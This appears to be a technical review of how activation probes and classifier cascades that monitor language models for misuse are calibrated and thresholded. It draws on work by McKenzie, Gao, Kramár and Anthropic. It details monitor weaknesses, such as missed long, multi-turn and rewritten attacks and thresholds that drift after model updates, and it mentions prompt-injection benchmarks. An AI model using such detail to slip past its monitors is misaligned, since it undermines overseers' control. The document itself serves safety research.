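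The researchers tested the probes on six existing datasets: conversations with harmful requests, conversations in which a model uses software tools, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and multilingual prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The average text length ranges from 23 to 804 tokens across these datasets, compared with 99 in the synthetic data, and the vocabulary also differs greatly. GPT-4o supplied the labels. The researchers agreed with its labels in 87% of the cases they checked, and with one another in 78%.

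The AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic test data. On the six other datasets, the attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.916. This probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% FPR, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using the probe as a first filter, with an FPR of 20% to 40%, and passing what it flags to a monitor that uses more compute. Probes on two smaller models had average AUROCs of 0.887 and 0.913, so the method doesn't depend on a very large model.

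The calibration curves show that the probes mostly underestimated the stakes. Calibration was worst on the mental health posts and the doctor-patient dialogues, where McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the small number of cases per bin. They don't report a summary figure such as the ECE. Most of the language-model monitors were poorly calibrated too.

A difference in prevalence probably doesn't explain this underestimation. The test sets are half high-stakes, and the two classes should be about equally common in the training data too, because the researchers generated those examples in pairs. The prevalence correction would therefore add a constant close to zero. Instead, the cases within each class had changed. On the mental health posts, the probes raised false alarms on short remarks without context, such as a question about a schedule. On the tool-use conversations, they missed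 cases where the stakes depended on the setting. For example, a request for a share price can be high-stakes if a financial company trades on the answer.

Probabilities that are too low on the balanced test could easily be too high in live traffic. Suppose a probe gives 30% to a group of conversations, half of which are high-stakes in the balanced test. If only one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes in traffic, label shift would lower the true frequency in that group to 1%, and the probe's 30% would be far too high. A developer who raised the probabilities to match the balanced test would make them worse in traffic.

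Training on a few examples from the target data improved the probe's ranking. McKenzie and colleagues, in a post about their paper, report that 32 labelled examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 and that 256 raised it above 0.97. The comparison covers only the four datasets from which they had set aside examples for development. They also say that the probe with 256 examples beat every language-model monitor, but the paper gives the best monitor's AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, so the size of the lead is unclear. Half of the added examples were high-stakes. Training on them can help a probe recognise high-stakes conversations in the new data, but the developer still has to correct the probe's probabilities for how common such conversations really are.

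In the same post, the researchers write that poor calibration "isn't necessarily problematic for filtering applications", but that decisions affecting users would require a correction. The claim about filtering is right for a filter that passes on a fixed share of the highest scores, but less clear for the one they tested, which sent the cases nearest the median score to a second monitor. The median lies where the two classes meet in a balanced test, but in the middle of the benign requests in the example traffic. Passing on the 10% of requests nearest the median in that traffic would send about 0.5% of the harmful ones to the second monitor, while passing on the highest-scoring 10% would send 89%. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using their median-based rule in deployment.

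### Measured calibration in other probes

Most measurements of calibration come from probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state just before the final answer, using 10,000 trivia questions. On further questions from the same source, the probe was much better calibrated than the confidence the model stated in words:

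| Language model | Share of answers correct | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 66% | 0.247 | 0.023 |

The probe was also substantially better calibrated across all four benchmarks. But when the researchers used it to pick the best of several answers to the same question, it did about as well as choosing the most common answer. A probe can give accurate probabilities by detecting which questions are hard, even if it isn't much good at separating right and wrong answers to the same question.

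A comparison with other signals is less favourable to probes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared two probes on hidden states, one linear and one a small neural network, with confidence measures calculated from the model's outputs. Before recalibration, the linear probe had the best Brier score, 0.198, and the neural network had the best ECE. After Platt scaling, the ECE of entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs, fell from 0.629 to 0.025, below the two probes' 0.072 and 0.039. Entropy's original ECE was high largely because its values were not designed to be probabilities. The linear probe still had the best Brier score after scaling, so the best signal depends on which metric is used.

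Detectors of hallucination, where a model states something false or unsupported, can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. *HalluScan* (2026) compared six detectors, though the ones it describes are not activation probes. The detector with the second-highest AUROC had an ECE of 0.372. Among the answers it scored from 0.05 to 0.20, between 39% and 69% were hallucinated. The best-calibrated detector had an ECE of 0.083 after a correction to its scores, but it ranked fourth by AUROC.

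These studies involve common labels, which makes calibration easier to measure and repair. *LProp* (2026), on uncertainty in AI agents, recalibrated its predictions of failure with a form of Platt scaling, using 103 to 123 labelled examples per setting. A random sample of 120 requests from the example traffic would have an 89% chance of containing no harmful requests. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which uses the ECE and the Brier score to evaluate probes for true statements, gives 0.25 as the Brier score of a probe that always outputs 50%. That baseline is far too lenient for a rare label.

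A probe calibrated on one set of questions also may not be calibrated on a harder set. If a model answers 73% of the training questions correctly but only 30% of the new ones, the label-shift correction lowers an 80% probability of a correct answer to 39%. The correction assumes that right answers to hard questions produce the same distribution of scores as right answers to easy ones. The model may well be less certain when it answers hard questions correctly, so the developer needs labelled answers to the harder questions to check this assumption.

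## Does a threshold keep its false-alarm rate after testing?

Suppose an operator wants the example probe to flag at most 1% of benign requests. She scores 1,000 benign requests not used in training and sets the threshold at the 11th-highest score, so ten score above it. The measured FPR is 1%, but another sample of 1,000 would have given a different threshold. If she repeated the procedure many times with new samples, the true FPR would exceed 1% in 58% of the repetitions.

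In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this problem with 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 cases, about half of them negative. In each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the negatives. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%, and choosing thresholds by cross-validation did no better.

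### The minimum number of negatives

Tong and colleagues use the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which limits the FPR, and require that limit to hold with a chosen probability. Meeting this requirement takes a minimum sample size.

Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 5%, and she uses the highest score among n benign requests as her threshold. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all benign requests exceed. Her threshold is too low only if all n requests score below t. Each does so with probability 0.95, so if they are independent, the probability that they all do is 0.95ⁿ. This must be no more than 0.05, which gives

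n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

She therefore needs 59 benign requests. For other limits, again with 95% confidence, the numbers are:

| FPR limit | Result of the formula | Negatives needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4 | 29 |
| 5% | 58.4 | 59 |
| 1% | 298.1 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,994.2 | 2,995 |

The minimum is roughly three divided by the limit. (Tong and colleagues print 45 for the 10% limit, but that is the number for a 5% limit with 90% confidence.)

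An operator who has only the minimum pays for the guarantee in recall, because a threshold at the highest of 299 scores is usually much stricter than a 1% limit requires. With more negatives, she can allow some of them to score above the threshold. She can allow k if a true FPR of exactly 1% would produce k or fewer false alarms in her sample at most 5% of the time. For the example probe, the typical results are:

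| Negatives | Allowed above the threshold | Median true FPR | Recall at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.23% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.69% | 51% |
| 30,000 | 271 | 0.91% | 55% |

If she knew the benign distribution exactly, recall at a 1% FPR would be 57%.

The method uses only negatives to set the threshold, so the threshold doesn't depend on how common the classes are. It also makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) compares this threshold with one that minimises the total number of errors. In its example, making positives twice as common as negatives moves the error-minimising threshold to a point where the FPR is 25.7%, while the Neyman-Pearson threshold doesn't move and has an FPR of 5%.

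The operator can use the same calculation to limit misses instead of false alarms, but she then needs a sample of harmful requests. It would have to contain at least 59 independent requests for her to be 95% confident of missing at most 5% of harmful ones.

### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise and needs fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the expected loss, averaged over all the calibration samples that the operator might have drawn. For false alarms, their rule allows k of n negatives above the threshold if

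(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ FPR limit

By setting the threshold at the highest score among 99 negatives, an operator can therefore meet a 1% limit on the false-positive rate (FPR) on average. But the true FPR exceeds 1% for 37% of the samples she might have drawn, and she can't tell whether hers is one of them.

The rule covers any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to limit the share of polyp pixels that a model misses in medical images. They set a target of 10% and used 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from the finite size of the test sets.

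*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of guarantee on monitors that check a language model's output as it appears. In one test, a verifier model scored each step of a solution to a mathematics problem, and the monitor raised an alarm as soon as one step's score crossed the threshold. Both methods met their guarantees, and the average guarantee led to more detections because its threshold is less cautious.

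The monitors' detection rate depended on which score they used. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors using the verifier's scores caught more than 90% of wrong solutions. When Schirmer and colleagues instead used the generating model's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation, the monitors caught about 50%. These experiments allowed false-alarm rates of 5% to 50%, so they provide no evidence about detection at 1% or below.

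### Messages, tasks and repeated attempts

Schirmer and colleagues count at most one false alarm per solution, however many steps it has. This choice of alarm unit, the item for which the operator bears the consequences of a false alarm, can matter more than the precision of the threshold.

Suppose a probe checks every message in a task and the system stops the task at the first alarm. If the FPR is 5% per message and a benign task has ten independent messages, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 20 messages it is 64%.

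Messages in one task are rarely independent. If a microbiologist uses the same technical terms throughout, the probe may flag all ten of her messages or none. Gao points out that a 5% false-alarm rate per message implies only that between 5% and 50% of ten-message tasks will contain at least one false alarm. The share is 5% if false alarms always affect all ten messages together, and 50% if no two occur in the same task.

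To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% across ten independent messages, the operator would have to lower the FPR per message to 0.51%. The example probe would then catch 47% of single harmful messages instead of 80%. The loss would be smaller for a task with several harmful messages, because the probe would have several chances to catch one.

If the operator sets the threshold using only the highest score from each benign task, she doesn't have to guess how strongly scores within a task depend on each other. But she then needs 59 independent benign tasks for a 5% limit, so 59 messages from six tasks are not enough. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) likewise advises calibrating by batch or specimen when images from the same one are correlated. It adds that 150 normal images can't support a 1% limit with 95%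 confidence, which is consistent with the minimum of 299 for that limit.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao tested whether activation monitors with high AUROCs also work at thresholds chosen in this way. The audit covers four settings:

- **High-stakes inputs.** The monitor detects high-stakes inputs in data from McKenzie and colleagues.
- **Refusals.** The monitor predicts, before the answer begins, whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request.
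- **AgentDojo.** In this benchmark, an AI agent reads a tool's output that contains a planted instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out.
- **Web agent.** The monitor predicts whether an agent working in a customer-management program will fail its task.

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used observable information, mainly text, with one that used activations and a joint monitor that used both. Outside the high-stakes setting, the text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

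To set the thresholds, Gao took the highest score in each negative unit of the calibration data. The threshold was the lowest of these scores for which the upper 95% confidence limit on the FPR stayed within the budget. If none qualified, the system raised no alarms. Gao then applied the locked thresholds to the test data. The table gives the budget first, then the FPR and TPR that each monitor actually had:

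| Setting and monitor | AUROC | 5% budget: FPR / TPR | 10% budget: FPR / TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, text | 0.940 | 0.3% / 38% | 5.0% / 67% |
| High stakes, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61% | 11.8% / 74% |
| Refusals, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5% | 20.0% / 58% |
| AgentDojo, activations at last token | 0.803 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
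| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 11% |
| Web agent, activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

For the audit, Gao had required a TPR of 80% at both budgets, which is not a universal standard. No monitor met it, but the reasons differ.

The web-agent setting had only 23 independent negatives for calibration. At 95% confidence, even a 10% limit on the false-positive rate (FPR) needs 29, and the strictest limit that 23 can support is about 12%. The system therefore never raised an alarm, so its FPR of zero is not evidence of how well the monitor works.

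The high-stakes setting also had too few negatives. There were 69, so the threshold for the 5% budget had to be their highest score. At that threshold, the joint monitor caught 64% of positives with an FPR of 0.7%. At the looser threshold it caught 74% with an FPR of 2.3%, so at a true FPR of 5% it would have caught at least 74% on this test. Much of the gap between its AUROC of 0.957 and its recall of 64% therefore comes from the cautious threshold.

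The refusal setting had 372 negatives, so its thresholds could come much closer to the false-positive budget. Raising the joint monitor's FPR from 2.4% to 9.1% increased recall only from 72% to 78%, because many of the remaining positives scored no higher than ordinary negatives. Without the confidence margin, the activation monitor's recall at the 5% setting would have been only 75%.

The gap is much larger for the AgentDojo monitor that averages activations, which had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget. Part of the reason is that the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, while the threshold applies to cases, each of which contains up to ten attempts at the same task. A safe case therefore has up to ten chances to include an attempt with an unusually high score, and the highest scores among the calibration cases determine the threshold.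 With only 38 positive cases, the true recall could be as high as 9%.

Gao also recalculated the AgentDojo results with fewer attempts per case, setting new thresholds each time. At the 5% budget, the text monitor caught 36% of positive cases with one attempt and 5% with ten. The one-attempt figure is based on 14 positive cases, and the mix of cases also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Still, a result for ten attempts can't be applied to a system that tries each task once.

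**A shift between calibration and test data.** AgentDojo had 100 negative calibration cases, enough for either budget. For the 10% budget, the confidence limit on the last-token monitor's false-positive rate was 8.9%. On the 75 negative test cases, however, that monitor raised 14 false alarms (18.7%), and the text and joint monitors each raised 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the last-token monitor would raise 14 or more false alarms only 0.17% of the time. More calibration cases of the same kind would not have fixed this. The text monitor also exceeded the budget, so the shift was not specific to activations.

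False alarms can also concentrate in one part of the traffic. At the 5% budget, both of the text monitor's false alarms in AgentDojo came from tasks in the messaging program Slack. The monitor's FPR was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall, so keeping the average FPR under a limit doesn't keep it under that limit for every tool.

In one experiment, the monitor with the lower AUROC did better at a fixed FPR budget. Gao trained a refusal monitor to maximise the partial AUC up to an FPR of 10% instead of the full AUC. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

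The audit gives some support to activation monitors. At the 5% budget, adding activations to the text monitor raised recall by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43) in the high-stakes setting and by 11 points (8 to 14) in the refusal setting. The high-stakes comparison slightly overstates the gain, because the text monitor used only simple word features and its threshold turned out stricter. In AgentDojo, adding activations did not help.

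Gao is the sole author. The two agent settings have small test sets, and AgentDojo had 38 positive cases, two below the minimum Gao had set in advance. The high-stakes and refusal analyses are retrospective, because Gao had seen earlier results on those benchmarks. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appear in the training data, though the joint monitor did about as well on the other 762, with 71% recall at the 5% budget. The four settings are not a random sample of monitors, so they can't show how often monitors fail.

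### When benign traffic changes

Shifts like the one in AgentDojo appear in many other detectors. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on detecting prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false-alarm rate on new benign traffic. It warns that developers often set thresholds on curated instructions, which can differ greatly from what real users write.

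*CyberCane* (2026) set thresholds for phishing detection at a 1% FPR on two older email collections and applied them to a collection from 2025. The FPRs of three ordinary classifiers rose to between 20% and 23%, although they still caught at least 98% of the phishing emails. Even with a threshold that gave no false positives in the validation data, the best of the three flagged 8.9% of legitimate emails. All three stayed near the 1% target when the emails used to set the threshold and those used to test it came from the same collection.

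The size of the error is hard to predict. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) transferred thresholds with a 5% false-positive target between two datasets of images and text. The thresholds missed the false-positive criterion in 9 of 16 configurations for one model and 11 of 16 for another. The highest false-positive rate was 79%.

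*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares an agent's text with known examples. The guardrail raised no alarms on 192 calibration cases for either of two models. If those cases were independent and typical of later ones, the false-alarm rate would be below 1.6% with 95% confidence. On new kinds of legitimate task, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. The strict threshold also reduced detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19, so the operator would have lost recall without getting a low false-alarm rate.

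A threshold's false-alarm rate can change across datasets even when AUROC stays high. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Its AUROC was between 0.965 and 1.000 on conversations, mathematics problems and programming tasks. But the average score of clean inputs ranged from 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for mathematics problems, so one threshold could not give the same FPR on both. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the best threshold for classifiers of malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

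### When the language model changes

An update to the language model can shift a probe's scores even if users send the same requests as before. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measured this with thresholds set for a 1% FPR. Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions raised the FPR from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Across 18 main comparisons, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. A fall is harder to notice because reviewers see fewer false alarms, though the probe may be missing more harmful requests.

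Some kinds of model update harm probes much more often than others. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four properties on two open-weight models after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with small added sets of weights did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method.

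Small changes in AUROC again came with larger changes in recall. For the probes that detect harmful requests, the median fall across all updates was 0.024 in AUROC and 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% FPR. Each test set had at most about 150 negatives, so the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on the one or two highest-scoring negatives. Measuring recall at a fixed FPR also means resetting the threshold after each update, so these figures leave out the harm from keeping the old threshold.

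Duan repaired the probes without new labels by running the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, then fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or reached an AUROC of 0.70. Neither criterion tests the threshold, so an operator would still have to check it.

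### Resetting a threshold without labels

An operator can estimate a probe's FPR on live traffic without labels. Almost all live requests are benign, so the share of all requests that the probe flags is close to its FPR. If the operator sets the threshold so that the example probe flags 1% of recent traffic, the FPR is 0.94%. It could not exceed 1.001% even if the probe caught no harmful requests. The operator can repeat this check after every model update, using far more requests than anyone could label.

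She can't detect a change in recall from unlabelled traffic. Suppose an update lowers the average harmful score from 2.5 to 1.5 and leaves benign scores unchanged. The probe would still flag about 1% of traffic at the old threshold, but it would catch only 20% of harmful requests instead of 57%. To notice the change, she has to run known harmful requests through the updated model.

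## What threshold choice does to misuse probes in production

An operator who can measure a probe's error rates still has to choose its threshold. Kramár and colleagues describe how they made this choice for probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, but the error rates below come from test sets, not from that deployment. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because they look much like questions from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat like ordinary programming requests.

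### Weighting false alarms and misses

Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted error on validation data:

weighted error = (50 × FPR on ordinary requests + 2 × FPR on benign security questions + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 57

Their published test errors match this formula when each rate is averaged over the datasets of its kind. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and the probe should almost never flag an ordinary request, while occasional false alarms on security questions are acceptable.

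The formula weights the false-positive rate (FPR) ten times as heavily as the miss rate, but in the example traffic a single miss still counts as much as about 100 false alarms. One percentage point of FPR is 9,990 false alarms, ten percentage points of missed attacks are 100 requests, and the formula treats the two as equal. If only one request in 100,000 were harmful, the same weights would make a miss as bad as about 10,000 false alarms. An operator who thinks in terms of the cost-based cut-off should therefore use her own prevalence to convert such weights into a ratio of false alarms per miss before adopting them.

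Whether the weight on security questions is effectively low also depends on how common they are. If there is one security question for every 25 ordinary requests, every false alarm counts equally under the weights of 2 and 50. At one per hundred, a false alarm on a security question counts four times as much as one on an ordinary request.

The weight of 2 probably had no effect on the threshold. The paper's overview of its data shows only short ordinary requests and short attacks being used for validation, though an appendix also lists validation counts for other sets.

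In earlier work Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. They changed it because the probes then missed too many attacks. For the probe design they eventually selected, the results were:

| Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short security questions flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
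| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |

The lower weight would cause about 4,900 fewer false alarms and 81 more missed attacks per million requests in the example traffic, if the attacks resembled the short ones in the test. An operator who considers a miss worse than about 60 false alarms should prefer the higher weight.

The error weights can affect which version of a probe is chosen, as well as its threshold. Kramár and colleagues train each design from 100 random starting points and keep the version with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. For one design, reducing the weight on misses lowered the FPR on short ordinary requests from 0.4% to 0.2% but raised it on long ones from 6.5% to 19.3%. A stricter threshold on the same probe can't raise its FPR, so the new weights must have led them to keep a different version.

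They also tried fixed limits on the FPR, which are closer to the guaranteed rates of Neyman-Pearson classification, but found the results confusing because small changes in a probe could push it across a limit.

### One threshold for short and long prompts

A Gemini prompt can contain about a million tokens, enough for several collections of program code. Training on such prompts is expensive, so Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short ones and set the thresholds on short ones too. They then tested the probes on long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens in the benign set. Some of the results were:

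| Probe | Short attacks missed | Short ordinary requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 0.3% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

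The five probes differ by only a few percentage points on short prompts, but on long prompts two of them miss nearly every attack and one flags most ordinary requests.

Averaging explains the misses. If 100 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt are harmful, they make up 10% of the average, but in a million-token prompt they make up 0.01%. The attention probe can give harmful tokens more weight, but a million other tokens still dilute their effect. (Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but their results show the opposite fault.)

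Taking the maximum causes the false alarms because a longer text has more chances to contain a high score. Suppose the scores of benign tokens are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The highest score is typically about 3.2 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 4.8 in a text of a million, so a threshold of 4 would rarely flag the short text and nearly always flag the long one.

The selected probe calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest one, so distant tokens can't dilute a harmful passage and a single odd token has less influence. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

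A separate threshold for long prompts might also have greatly reduced the maximum-based probe's false positives. With misses weighted 1, that design flagged 23% of long ordinary requests instead of 82% and still caught more than 99% of long attacks. It therefore ranked long prompts much better than its 82% FPR would indicate, although the version of the probe may also have changed.

Measuring AUROC on data like the training data would not have revealed these failures. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public classification tasks, such as recognising news topics, with a different language model. The plain attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.98, at least as high as the selected design's. An evaluator who relied on that comparison could have deployed the design that misses 88% of long attacks.

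### The selected probe and the prompted Gemini models

Kramár and colleagues also gave the same prompts to Gemini models, with instructions to classify them:

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign prompts flagged** | | | |
| Short ordinary requests | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Long ordinary requests | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
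| Multi-turn security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Multi-turn | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known methods of bypassing safeguards | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks that a language model rewrote | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| **Weighted error** | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

The probe misses the same share of short attacks as Flash and half as many long ones. But it flags more than twice as many short ordinary requests and misses about twice as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks. It does better overall than the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weighted error is 3.71%.

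Kramár and colleagues claim in one place that their probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and in another that the probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro. The table supports only the second claim, since both models have a lower weighted error than every probe. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the confidence intervals overlap, so readers should be cautious about the ranking.

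The intervals also measure different things. A probe's interval shows how much the error would vary if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while a Gemini model's shows the uncertainty from a finite test set. Some of the test sets are small. The percentages for benign multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the probe's 11.5% and Flash's 19.7% are probably 7 and 12 of 61 conversations.

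The ranking by error also depends on the weights. With misses weighted 1, the selected probe has an error of 0.88%, Pro 0.94% and Flash 1.32%. The plain attention probe ties with Pro, although it misses 92% of long attacks. Flash's classifications are the same in both comparisons, because it answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust. Eight other prompts traded false alarms against misses, but none reduced both.

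### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

Kramár and colleagues got their best results from a cascade with two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if its probe score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Gemini classifies prompts with scores in between.

The search for thresholds starts with a system that sends every prompt to Gemini. At each step, the probe takes over more prompts, either by passing more of the lowest-scoring ones or by flagging more of the highest-scoring ones, whichever adds less error per Gemini call avoided. This is more flexible than sending Gemini the prompts that score within a fixed distance of a single threshold.

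The best cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. This is possible because the probe is reliable at extreme scores and Flash is better in between. Sending Flash still more prompts raises the error, since wrong answers from Flash then replace correct ones from the probe.

The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in most places and 3% in others. It puts the cost at roughly a fiftieth of running Flash on everything, which fits a share of 2% better than 8% unless the prompts sent to Flash are much shorter than average. The improvement in error is also uncertain, because the intervals are wide and the researchers used the test data to find the best point on the cost curve.

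### Choosing the band from probabilities

Kramár and colleagues need labelled prompts to find the two thresholds. With calibrated probabilities, an operator could calculate them from costs. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms and a call to the second classifier costs a tenth as much as a false alarm. Suppose also that the second classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 1% of benign ones, whatever the probe's score. For a request with probability p of being harmful, the expected costs, in false alarms, are:

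- Letting it pass: 100p
- Flagging it: 1 − p
- Sending it on: 0.1 + 10p + 0.01(1 − p)

Sending it on is cheapest when p is between 0.12% and 8.1%. For the example probe, that means scores between 1.33 and 3.04. The results per million requests in the example traffic are:

| Rule | Calls to second classifier | Harmful requests missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
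| Probe alone, threshold 2.17 | 0 | 371 | 14,964 | 52,100 |
| Cascade | 91,100 | 180 | 2,080 | 29,200 |

If the price of a call or the quality of the second classifier changes, the operator can recalculate the band without collecting new labels, but only if the probe's outputs are calibrated. With balanced training, the example probe gives the requests in this band probabilities of 55% to 99%. A developer who treated outputs between 25% and 75% as uncertain would flag everything above 75% outright, including about 45,600 benign requests per million.

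The Gemini probes' outputs would need a similar correction, because the listed training data include 1,928 short attack prompts and only 1,206 ordinary ones. They would also need a calibration check on long prompts, because a request never reaches the second classifier if the probe gives it a very low probability, as the mean-based probe presumably did with long attacks.

### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

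Anthropic also uses a probe as the first stage of a cascade. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this design on prompts about biological weapons. They trained linear probes on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Their best low-compute probe keeps a moving average of the token scores, giving each new token half the weight, and takes the highest value of that average. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model.

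They calculate the cost of a cascade as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts sent on. They leave out harmful prompts because these are a negligible part of real traffic. With the moving-average probe as the first stage, the cascade cost less than a tenth as much as running the largest classifier on everything, with no significant loss of performance. The costs are illustrative, since the real ones are confidential, and nobody had attacked these classifiers directly.

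In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a moving-average probe flagged 14% of long ordinary requests and 75% of benign multi-turn security conversations. Those rates would be intolerable if every flag led to a refusal, but in a cascade, where a flag only triggers a further check, they mainly raise the cost of running the system.

The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* applies a linear probe to the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model generates its response. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Unlike Google DeepMind's cascade, it never refuses a request because of the probe alone.

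Without an upper threshold, the example cascade above would make about 1,500 more calls and raise about 1,170 fewer false alarms, but miss 29 more harmful requests.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it act on the results. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges ended without a refusal. The paper compares four systems:

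| System | Computing cost relative to the last generation | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language-model classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe made the cascade about eight times cheaper but did not reduce refusals. In the cascade without a probe, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cost, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Removing the first-stage cost and escalating 5.5% instead of 10% would lower the relative cost from 27.8% to 3.5%, exactly as reported. (An abstract for the conference version gives a refusal rate of 0.036%, which belongs to the cascade without a probe.)

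Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system refuses harmless queries 87% less often than the original and adds only about 1% to the main model's compute. The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). But the 0.38% is an increase in refusals, equal to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, while the 0.05% is the share of queries refused in a different month. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the fall is about a third.

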